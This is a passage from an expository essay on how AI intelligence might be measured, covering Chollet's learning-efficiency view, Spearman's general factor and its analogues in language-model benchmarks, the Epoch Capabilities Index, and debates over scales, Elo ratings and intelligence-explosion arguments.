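The score also leaves out everything that happened before the first move, such as Astra's training or a tester's childhood. Chollet wrote in 2019 that examiners shouldn't use this kind of test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Language models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and it is hard to tell how much of that helps with a new game. Astra's result is therefore good evidence that it can pick up unfamiliar games quickly, but weak evidence about how efficiently it turned its training into skill. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

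### The case for counting abilities

Astra's two results leave open whether it meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, as EconoTimes (2026) points out. That definition is about economically valuable work, so it counts what a system can do, regardless of how it learned to do it.

CeSIA defends this approach for safety reasons. If a program can break into a hospital's computers, the patients are in the same danger whether it worked out the method itself or memorised it. CeSIA quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who advises talking about capabilities instead of intelligence when discussing risks, partly because some people dismiss the risks by saying that intelligence is poorly defined.

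One of the oldest arguments about superintelligence also depends only on what a machine can do, however it acquired the skill. In a 1965 passage that Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still.

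Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people want a system only to do a task exactly as specified. He objects to using it for systems that must handle situations their developers didn't foresee. For example, OpenAI Five's wins against champions did not indicate that amateurs would soon beat it.

A system that could do everything would satisfy both sides, because doing everything includes learning an unfamiliar game in a few minutes. The two sides disagree about systems that can do a lot but learn inefficiently.

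### A slow learner that knows almost everything

A system could outperform the best specialists at 99% of the mental work people do today, yet need 1,000 hours of practice to learn an unfamiliar task that a person learns in ten.

Chollet's formula gives the system no credit for the 99% of tasks it could do before the test began, and very little for the rest. It could easily score lower than an average teenager. An examiner could raise the score by treating the system's original training as part of the test, but the score would still be low because that training involved an enormous amount of experience. Yet this system could design drugs, run companies and plan cyberattacks better than anyone alive. A government that relied on its learning score would badly underestimate what it can do. By Bostrom's definition, which is based on performance, the system would probably be superintelligent.

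But the 99% figure would not last. Suppose that each year new kinds of work replace 5% of the old, and that the system takes three years to master each new kind. At any time it would be behind on about 15% of the work. If it took only a month, it would be behind on about 0.4%. Slow learning would hurt it most where people keep changing what they do, as opponents in a war or a market would if they discovered this weakness.

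It might also limit the system's research, though less than one would expect. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. Yet it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, even with its memory intact. If OpenAI's account is right, a system can make discoveries in a field it knows well and still be worse than most people at learning an unfamiliar game.

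The reverse case is a system that knows nothing but can learn any job in an hour. It would do very well on Chollet's measure. On its first day, a count of its abilities would be zero, but a year later it could be more capable than the slow learner. Anyone trying to predict what a system will be able to do therefore needs to know how quickly it learns. An examiner who counts abilities can test this by including unfamiliar tasks and limiting the practice allowed on each. The slow learner would fail those tasks but keep its credit for the rest, so its total would depend on how much of the test was unfamiliar.

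## Is there one ability behind the scores?

A system's total score depends on which tasks the examiner includes. The choice of tasks would matter much less if a single ability determined how well systems did on every task, because any large and varied set would then give nearly the same ranking. Psychologists have looked for such an ability in people for more than a century, and researchers now use the same methods on AI models.

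### Spearman's schoolboys

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at an English preparatory school on their performance in school subjects, their musical talent, and how well they could tell two nearly identical tones apart. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of abilities, which is 1 if the two scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they show no tendency to do so.

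| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, and they get smaller towards the bottom and the right of the table with hardly an exception. Spearman explained both patterns with a general factor, now called g, that contributes to every ability in different amounts. Each score is then

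score = a × g + a part specific to that subject

where a is the subject's loading, its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to each other, the correlation between two subjects is the product of their loadings.

Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. The correlations among classics, French and English give classics a squared loading of 0.83 × 0.78 / 0.67, or 0.97, so its loading is 0.98. Dividing 0.83 and 0.78 by 0.98 gives loadings of 0.84 for French and 0.79 for English. The same method gives 0.71 for mathematics, 0.67 for pitch and 0.64 for music, using only their correlations with classics. If these loadings are right, music should have correlations of 0.54 with French, 0.51 with English, 0.46 with mathematics and 0.43 with pitch. The actual correlations are 0.57, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.40.

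A squared loading is the share of the variation in scores on a subject that g accounts for. The average over these six abilities is 61%. Modern programs find the loadings that best fit all the correlations at once. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that g usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores in large studies of people.

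Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", but he didn't try to explain what it was. Later evidence shows that g is at least a stable quantity. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which different sets of tests produced versions of g that correlated above 0.95 with each other. It also describes g as a strong predictor of job performance and education.

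### Thomson's dice

Tests can all correlate even if they have no single ability in common. Suppose a pupil's score on each of three tests is the total of two dice. Test 1 uses the red and blue dice, test 2 the blue and green, and test 3 the green and red. Each pair of tests shares one die out of two, so each correlation is 0.5. Spearman's method would produce a g that accounts for half the variation in every test, though no die counts towards all three.

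In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) built a larger version with 145 dice and ten imaginary tests. Of the dice, 109 counted towards only one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five each. Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times to represent a class of 36 boys. In Spearman's check, a value close to 1 is taken as a sign of a general factor, and the dice gave 1.04. Thomson argued that Spearman's calculations couldn't be used to distinguish a general factor from a set of overlapping smaller ones, but he didn't conclude that general ability is a fiction.

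Thomson had arranged the dice carefully to get this result, but his later theory didn't need a special arrangement. In that theory, the mind contains a great many small "bonds", and each test uses a random selection of them. If one test uses 64% of the bonds and another uses 36%, their expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.36), or 0.48. A single g with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 gives the same correlation.

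Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that Thomson's later theory assumes the g it was supposed to replace, because a bond that can help with any test is already a small unit of general ability. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to Thomson's dice, none of which could help with more than half of the tests. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that Thomson's later model and Spearman's are "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works. Abilities could also correlate because they help each other develop, as when a child who reads well learns more history.

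Which explanation is right hardly matters for predicting how well a person will do on a new test, but it matters more for building machines. If one ability lies behind all the scores, an engineer who improves it improves performance on every test, whereas if there are many, she could improve some and leave the rest far behind.

### What an IQ score can say

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". He meant this as a narrow definition for psychologists to use until further observation allowed them to extend it, not as a dismissal of the tests. He compared intelligence to the power of an engine and special abilities to the machines it drives. Some competent army surgeons had scored badly on the tests, and Boring thought this showed only that they had taken longer to acquire their skill.

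An IQ score is a person's rank in a population, converted to a scale. Test makers give the test to a large sample of people, rank them by performance, and assign scores so that they form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15.

| IQ | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 1 in 740 |
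| 160 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 195 | 1 in 8 billion |

IQ is a rank among about eight billion people, so nobody can have an IQ much above 195. In practice the highest measurable IQ is much lower, because a sample of a few thousand people is too small to establish what score one person in a million would reach.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455, which is 424 standard deviations above the average. He says we would have no idea what such an AI could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could be a collection of special programs for solving IQ test puzzles.

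Even among people, IQ is a poor guide to how good someone is at one particular thing. Scott Alexander (2023) mentions in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* that the former chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test. About one person in a hundred, or roughly 80 million people, scores that high.

### The same pattern in language models

Researchers look for a general factor in AI by treating models as the pupils and benchmarks as the school subjects. Ilić and Gignac took 3,862 language models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, which left 591. All the correlations between their 12 tests were positive, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. They also found a smaller factor that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

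Other researchers have used different models and tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three correlated factors instead of one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor in scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied more recent scores from the same company, including some on benchmarks that imitate paid professional work.

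| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of the variation that tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 66% of all variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% of all variation |
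| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component with 79% of all variation |

Zhu's 96 entries include some models more than once with different settings. A "component" is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. It is similar to a factor, but it also includes variation specific to one test.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because they mostly restate the average correlation. If k tests all have a correlation of r with each other, the first component's share is

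r + (1 − r)/k

With 12 tests and Zhu's average correlation of 0.79, the formula gives 81%, close to the share that Zhu found. For the same average correlation, fewer tests give a higher share. Even with four completely unrelated tests, the first component would account for 25% of the variance.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu keeps a factor only if it explains more than a factor found in random numbers would, which leaves one factor. According to Zhu, another team used a looser rule on 60 models and 44 benchmarks and found eight.

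Krakauer believes that the general factor in AI is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next few months, and 64% after developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. He suggests that reasoning models are becoming specialists. But the last figure comes from only four models. With four models, the first component's share can't be lower than a third even if the scores are random, and one unusual model can change it a lot. Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Zhu's larger and later sample still has one dominant factor, though it uses different benchmarks.

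### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Developers stop using a benchmark once their models get nearly everything right, so an old AI model and a new one may have no benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, makes them comparable by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and apply it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

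Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Here is an example with two benchmarks that both have a slope of 1:

| Model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Capability |
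|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | Not tested | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| New | Not tested | 88% | 4 |

If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, the old model has a capability of 0. A model that scores 88% is 2 points above the benchmark's difficulty, so the middle model is at 2. It scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 2, which puts the new model at 4. The old and new models never took the same test, but the formula predicts that the old one would score 12% on the hard benchmark and the new one 98% on the easy one. With real data, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the known scores.

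The method assumes that one number is enough for each model, so it can't show that there is only one ability. If one model is better at programming and another is better at interpreting pictures, the formula treats one of these results as an error. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, but find that the single number usually predicts benchmark scores well. They also describe an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component. Its author called this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models tended to be strong at programming but weak at mathematics and vision.

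### One ability, or newer models?

Models from different years can produce a general factor even if the abilities tested are unrelated. Suppose four models take tests of mathematics and law.

| Model | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, A | 30 | 40 |
| 2024, B | 40 | 30 |
| 2026, A | 70 | 80 |
| 2026, B | 80 | 70 |

The correlation over all four models is 0.88. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at law. In the same way, children's foot size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age. Spearman knew about this problem and adjusted some of his school rankings for age.

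Zhu similarly adjusted for each model's release date, which alone accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. After the adjustment, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

Model size has a similar effect. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) notes that size explained 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. When Kearns adjusted the scores on a public leaderboard for size, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

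A correlation of 0.48 is about as high as the typical correlation between mental tests in people, so the general factor isn't only due to some models being newer and bigger. We also can't tell from these adjustments what the removed part of the correlation was. Newer models might do better at everything because developers have improved one general ability, such as the ability to learn from examples, or because they collected more mathematics problems, legal documents and computer code and trained the models on each. Release date and size would matter in either case. Ilić and Gignac leave the question open and call their factor "artificial general ability" because the models may have learned a lot without being intelligent.

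Experiments could help distinguish the two explanations. For example, a developer could train a model further on mathematics alone, then test it on law. If its law scores rose by as much as they usually do between model generations, that would be good evidence of a shared ability. If they stayed the same, the correlation would more likely be a result of training on both subjects.

Whatever its cause, the general factor is useful for prediction. Zhu hid one of four economic benchmarks at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A single average of those eleven accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, but the single average did better under another family of prediction methods, which fitted the data less well. A company that wants to predict a model's score on simulated office work therefore gains little from the separate benchmark scores once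 it knows their average. The average may be a much worse guide to real office work, which Zhu didn't test.

These results apply only to the kinds of systems in the sample. Language models have similar designs and learn from similar text. If researchers added Deep Blue, a translation program and a pocket calculator, each excellent at one task and useless at the others, the correlations would fall. Psychologists' "general intelligence" is thus a pattern among many individuals and not a level that one individual reaches, so even a group of very weak models can have a strong general factor.

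### Ten abilities with equal weights

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues use psychologists' research in a different way in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how close a model is, they start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities on the basis of a century of factor studies. They test ten domains:

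- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain counts for 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 did very well in mathematics and in reading and writing, but it scored zero for storing long-term memories. Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning that a system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others.

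The list of domains is much more useful than the total because it shows which human abilities a model lacks, and a developer can work on those. The total depends on weighting the domains equally, and there is no strong argument for doing that. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left out the storage of memories, GPT-5 would have scored 63%. If they had counted it twice, GPT-5 would have scored 52%. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would have given GPT-5 zero.

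The choice of ten domains is also open to question. According to Ilić and Gignac, the latest version of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has about 16 broad abilities. Psychologists identified these abilities by studying differences between people, and AI abilities may not divide up the same way. A person who can pass a university mathematics exam can also remember what happened yesterday, so a test of people doesn't need to check both. Krakauer adds that psychologists use "general intelligence" to refer to correlations between abilities, not to how many a system has.

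The scale stops at 100% because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to define AGI, not superintelligence. A system that barely matched a well-educated adult in all ten domains would get the same score as one far above that level.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no choice of domains and weights could solve this problem. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but see no uniquely correct way to sort all possible goals and environments into types or to weight them. One model could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible model could give it a very different number.

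They also object to using people as the standard. Apes presumably have some general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. People can't communicate with dolphins by echolocation or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would fail at almost any goal in the deep sea. Recognising objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, but it isn't clear that this should be grouped with solving word puzzles.

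Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities and failures in ways that we don't see in people. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes chatbots as "savant systems" that are far better than people at some tasks but worse at others that most adults find easy, such as counting. Developers would have to make these systems worse in some respects to give them the abilities of a normal person. Schneider warns that anyone who expects human-like AI to come before superintelligence may therefore be caught off guard.

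It also follows that one strange mistake is weak evidence about a system's other abilities. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a photograph by changing it in ways people don't notice. Critics often take this as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which we don't treat as proof that people lack intelligence. For the same reason, they don't accept a high IQ score as evidence that an AI can do other things.

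They are right that there is no single correct set of weights. But they also say that a single number loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, and language models' benchmark scores are strongly correlated. They could reply that benchmarks cover only a small part of what intelligence is for. Most benchmarks in these studies consist of text or code, and none tests whether a system can pick up a cup or notice that somebody is upset.

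Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and predict that savant systems are much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people in virtually all domains. This doesn't follow from their argument about measurement. Even if intelligence has thousands of dimensions that nobody can combine into one score, a system could outperform people on nearly all of them.

### Is a loose concept good enough?

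Alexander had answered a similar objection in his 2023 essay by comparing intelligence to physical strength. Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother in the sense that he would beat her at boxing, lifting weights, gripping things and so on, which doesn't require a single substance called strength. It may be impossible to say whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but lose at boxing. Similarly, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but there may be no answer to whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

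Alexander thinks words like "intelligence" and "strength" are useful as long as the abilities they cover are correlated. He reports a correlation of 0.72 between mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's left and right hands. If arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, he thinks we should stop talking about strength in general.

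This works for Einstein and the toddler but not for Einstein and Beethoven because a lead in one ability reliably predicts a lead in another only when it is large. Suppose scores follow bell curves and the correlation between mathematical and verbal ability is 0.72. A person who is two standard deviations ahead of another in mathematics then has a 93% chance of also being ahead in verbal ability. If she is only a fifth of a standard deviation ahead, the chance is 56%.

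Alexander, Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree on more than it seems, since none of them thinks that every pair of minds can be correctly ranked by intelligence. Alexander expects that a large enough AI with enough training data would be smarter than people in many ways, though perhaps not in all, just as people aren't smarter than chimpanzees in every way. He thinks this is enough for an intelligence explosion to make sense as an idea. He compares it to someone strong enough to open a tightly closed box of steroids, who could then use them to become even stronger. We can understand how that would happen without an exact measure of strength.

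The comparison is most convincing for language models of different generations, since their scores tend to rise together, and less convincing for a language model and a person. The 93% figure comes from a correlation among people, who have similar brains and childhoods, so it isn't the chance that an AI far ahead of a person in mathematics is also ahead at remembering what somebody told it last week.

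## What do the units of an intelligence score mean?

Suppose everybody agreed on how to rank all people and machines by intelligence, including hard comparisons like Einstein and Beethoven. They still couldn't tell from the ranking how much more intelligent one is than another, or whether AI progress is speeding up.

### Order, steps and ratios

In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by what their numbers mean. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, which don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured. A rise from 20°C to 30°C is half as large as a rise from 100°C to 120°C, and the same is true in Fahrenheit. But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length,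 has a true zero, so one length can be twice another.

An examiner could score five systems, ranked in an agreed order from least to most intelligent, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would fit the ranking equally well, and so would 50, 90, 99, 99.9 and 99.99. If developers released one system a year in that order, progress would look steady on the first set of scores, accelerating on the second and slowing on the third.

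Equal steps in length are meaningful because two one-metre rods laid end to end reach as far as a two-metre rod. Nobody can similarly combine two people of average intelligence to make one who is twice as intelligent.

Conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, can sometimes be used to find equal steps from only the order of results. Suppose success on a puzzle depends on the solver's ability and the puzzle's difficulty. Ben does as well on a medium puzzle as Ana does on an easy one, so his lead over her in ability exactly makes up for the extra difficulty. Cleo does as well on the medium puzzle as Ben does on the easy one, so her lead over Ben makes up for the same extra difficulty and equals Ben's lead over Ana.

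The method works only if the solvers come in the same order on every puzzle and the two leads are also equal on harder puzzles. Systems with uneven abilities fail the first requirement. For example, a language model may beat a person at algebra but lose to her at picture puzzles. Even when both requirements hold, the numbers can be written in more than one way. The theory adds ability and difficulty, but someone could describe the same results by raising 2 to the power of each number and multiplying, which would turn each one-unit step into a doubling.

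### A hundred Elo points a year

Chess shows how much this choice matters. The Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, predicts a player's expected score against a rival, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the rival's. Suppose a program gains 100 points a year and keeps playing a rival whose strength never changes.

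| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 | 85% |

The odds are the player's expected score divided by the rival's. If there are no draws, they are the odds of winning. All three columns describe the same progress, but the rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the expected score rises by less at each step (14, 12 and then 9 percentage points).

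Elo ratings give testable predictions, so they aren't arbitrary. If A scores 64% against B and B scores 64% against C, then A should score 76% against C. But these predictions don't determine which scale measures skill. As Ord points out, Elo is the logarithm of the strength that the Bradley-Terry model assigns each player. In that model, the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Adding 400 Elo points multiplies strength by ten.

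In a 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used Elo ratings to question the idea of an intelligence explosion. He noted that computer chess ratings had risen in a straight line for over 30 years, although computing power and algorithms had improved exponentially. Some readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that exponentiating the ratings would give a scale with identical predictions, but he considered Elo more natural. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

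This shows that Elo is convenient for ranking people at chess, but not that going from 3,400 to 3,600 takes the same increase in intelligence as going from 1,400 to 1,600. Felten's argument depends on something like the second claim, because without it a reader who prefers to measure strength can describe the same history as exponential growth in both inputs and results.

Winning odds may not be a good measure of chess ability. In the forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis says that the best programs will never lose to a person. By that measure they are infinitely better at chess, but we might hesitate to call them that. They win partly by finding brilliant moves, but mostly by avoiding clear mistakes. Strong programs also draw with each other so often that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions to find out which is better.

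If perfect play is possible, progress has a ceiling on either scale. Felten imagined a player who makes one wrong move every two games, and so plays half her games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, she gets half the points in her perfect games and at worst none in the others. She therefore scores at least 25%, which puts her at most about 200 Elo points below her opponent. Felten cited the chess researcher Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would be rated about 3,600. The best programs were then rated 3,400 to 3,500, and Felten expected ratings to level off within a few years.

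### Putting a price on errors

One reader told Felten that chess results only rank players, so any numbers assigned to their skill are arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably right for chess, but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition.

In his next post, on the blog Freedom to Tinker, he asked how much a falling error rate is worth. Suppose a company has 10,000 pictures to label each year, and a right label is worth $1 and a wrong one nothing. People get 5% wrong. A program starts at 20%, and its error rate halves every year. If the company always uses whichever makes fewer mistakes, the labels are worth $9,500 a year until the program catches up after two years. They are worth $9,750 the year after that and $9,875 a year later, and can never be worth more than $10,000. Half of the possible gain comes in the first year after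 the program catches up. On a graph covering several decades, the value of the labels would look like a single step.

Felten accepts that doing one task better may help with others, which would make the gain larger. His model also leaves out cost, and a cheap program might be worth using before it becomes as accurate as people. But once each mistake has a price, equal reductions in the number of mistakes are worth equal amounts. That justifies an interval scale for the value of labelling pictures, though not for the intelligence needed to do it.

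### What survives a change of scale

Ord applies the same point to models of an intelligence explosion. Many people recognise that there is no agreed idea of intelligence to measure, but he thinks far fewer recognise that an agreed ranking by intelligence would still not determine the scores. If a measure of intelligence grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. Anyone who says that intelligence is growing exponentially therefore has to specify the measure and explain why it is better than its logarithm.

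Changing the scale can also make faster-than-exponential growth disappear. Suppose a measure has the values 2, 16, 512 and 65,536 in successive years. It rises by factors of 8, 32 and 128, so its growth rate is increasing. The base-2 logarithms of these values are 1, 4, 9 and 16, which rise by factors of 4, 2.25 and about 1.8, so the growth rate is falling on the logarithmic scale.

A mathematical singularity, where a quantity goes to infinity by a definite date, depends less on the choice of measure. If a measure goes to infinity in 2040, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date. Ord doesn't know whether anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. He treats a singularity in a model as a sign that the model will stop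 being accurate before that date.

Measures that aren't similar can give conflicting results even about this. Engineers often measure a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose a system does one task an hour and becomes more reliable at a steady rate.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average hours per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 80% | 5 |
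| 4 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The time between failures goes to infinity in year 5 only because the system stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord compares this to the first mathematical description of a black hole, which had a singularity at the black hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the singularity came from their choice of coordinates. He thinks METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, is somewhat similar to a time between failures. If so, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on such tasks, not infinite intelligence.

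The two measures in the table always rank systems in the same order, but only one of them goes to infinity. So even if people agree on how to rank systems, the ranking doesn't determine whether there is a singularity.

A system may also make unlimited progress in one area without improving other abilities as much. Ord gives the example of a system with unlimited computing power. It could solve many problems but might still do badly on those with no clear way to rate an answer, since much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

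### Graphs of AI progress

People often use graphs to show whether AI progress is accelerating, but Lewis argues that no measure of general ability provides a suitable vertical axis. Such a graph needs an interval scale that measures the ability people care about. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Running speed also helps in football, but a player who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good a footballer. Similarly, a pupil who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

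The usual ways of turning test results into a scale rely on an assumption about the size of each step. IQ tests fit people's ranks to a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by convention. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-shaped logistic curve, which makes a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark about the same size as a rise from 88% to 98%. With the complementary log-log, another S-shaped curve that statisticians use, the first rise would be 1.8 times as large as the second.

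The choice can have strange consequences. Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to METR's time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. One reader replied that people should take the logarithm of the horizon, as Elo does with playing strength, which would give a straight line. Lewis agreed that this can make a graph easier to read, but taking the logarithm doesn't show whether ability is proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm.

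Another reader pointed out that the Epoch index and METR's horizon have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests they measure something in common. Lewis accepted this as evidence that some models are generally more capable than others, but not as a way to predict how much better a model with a given lead will do at something else. A third reader asked whether the exact shape of the curve matters if every measure is improving. It matters to someone who extends the curve to predict the year in which AI will do a particular job, but not to someone who only wants to know whether next year's models will be better.

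Not everyone agreed that the order is reliable either. One reader said that AI writing hadn't improved, although it had improved on every simple measure, such as grammar and vocabulary.

Lewis leaves open the possibility that a theory will do for intelligence what thermodynamics did for temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so temperature steps that were equal on an early mercury thermometer could be unequal on an alcohol one. Thermodynamics later provided a scale that doesn't depend on any particular liquid. Intelligence has no such theory yet. For now, another forum post, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, recommends tracking important milestones, and putting sample outputs side by side to show how much models have improved.

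### An endless series of smarter agents

Ordinary numbers might be unsuitable for measuring intelligence even if people could agree on what counts as an equal step. Samuel Alexander argues this in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*. He imagines a master agent that designs other agents forever, making each significantly more intelligent than the one before but deliberately keeping them all less intelligent than itself.

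Suppose every significant improvement adds at least one point. If the first agent scores 100, the second scores at least 101, and the millionth scores over a million. Whatever the master's score, one of its creations eventually exceeds it, which contradicts the story. Samuel Alexander sees no reason why the master couldn't stay ahead, at least among idealised agents. The contradiction arises because enough steps of equal size will exceed any ordinary number.

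The contradiction disappears if the steps can shrink. The agents could score 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, with the master at 1. Universal intelligence would have to work this way because it is never above 1. So the argument rules out a scale on which every significant improvement adds at least some fixed amount, but not numbers that show only the order. It also applies only to an endless series of agents, so any finite group of real systems can have ordinary numbers as scores.

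Samuel Alexander's solution is to use ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2 and ω². The designed agents could have levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the master at ω. Each agent would then be a full level above the one before it while remaining below the master.

To assign the levels, Samuel Alexander considers idealised agents that only prove theorems, and measures how large an ordinal each can describe with a computer program. A program that ends at once stands for 0, a program that prints that program stands for 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 stands for 2. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on in an endless loop stands for ω. To describe larger ordinals, an agent has to keep noticing patterns and finding ways to express them, which Alexander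 regards as a central part of intelligence.

He proves that an agent has a higher level than any other agent whose program it knows and which it knows to be truthful. The levels are ordinals, which can't decrease forever, so there can't be an endless chain of agents in which each knows these things about the next. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one. But a designer can build a machine without knowing that everything it will claim is true. Developers of language models do this, so the proof doesn't limit what they can build.

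### Measuring intelligence by growth rates

Hibbard proposed a different measure in 2011, based on a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The predictor tries to match the evader's digit, and the evader tries to avoid a match. The predictor wins if it eventually stops making mistakes.

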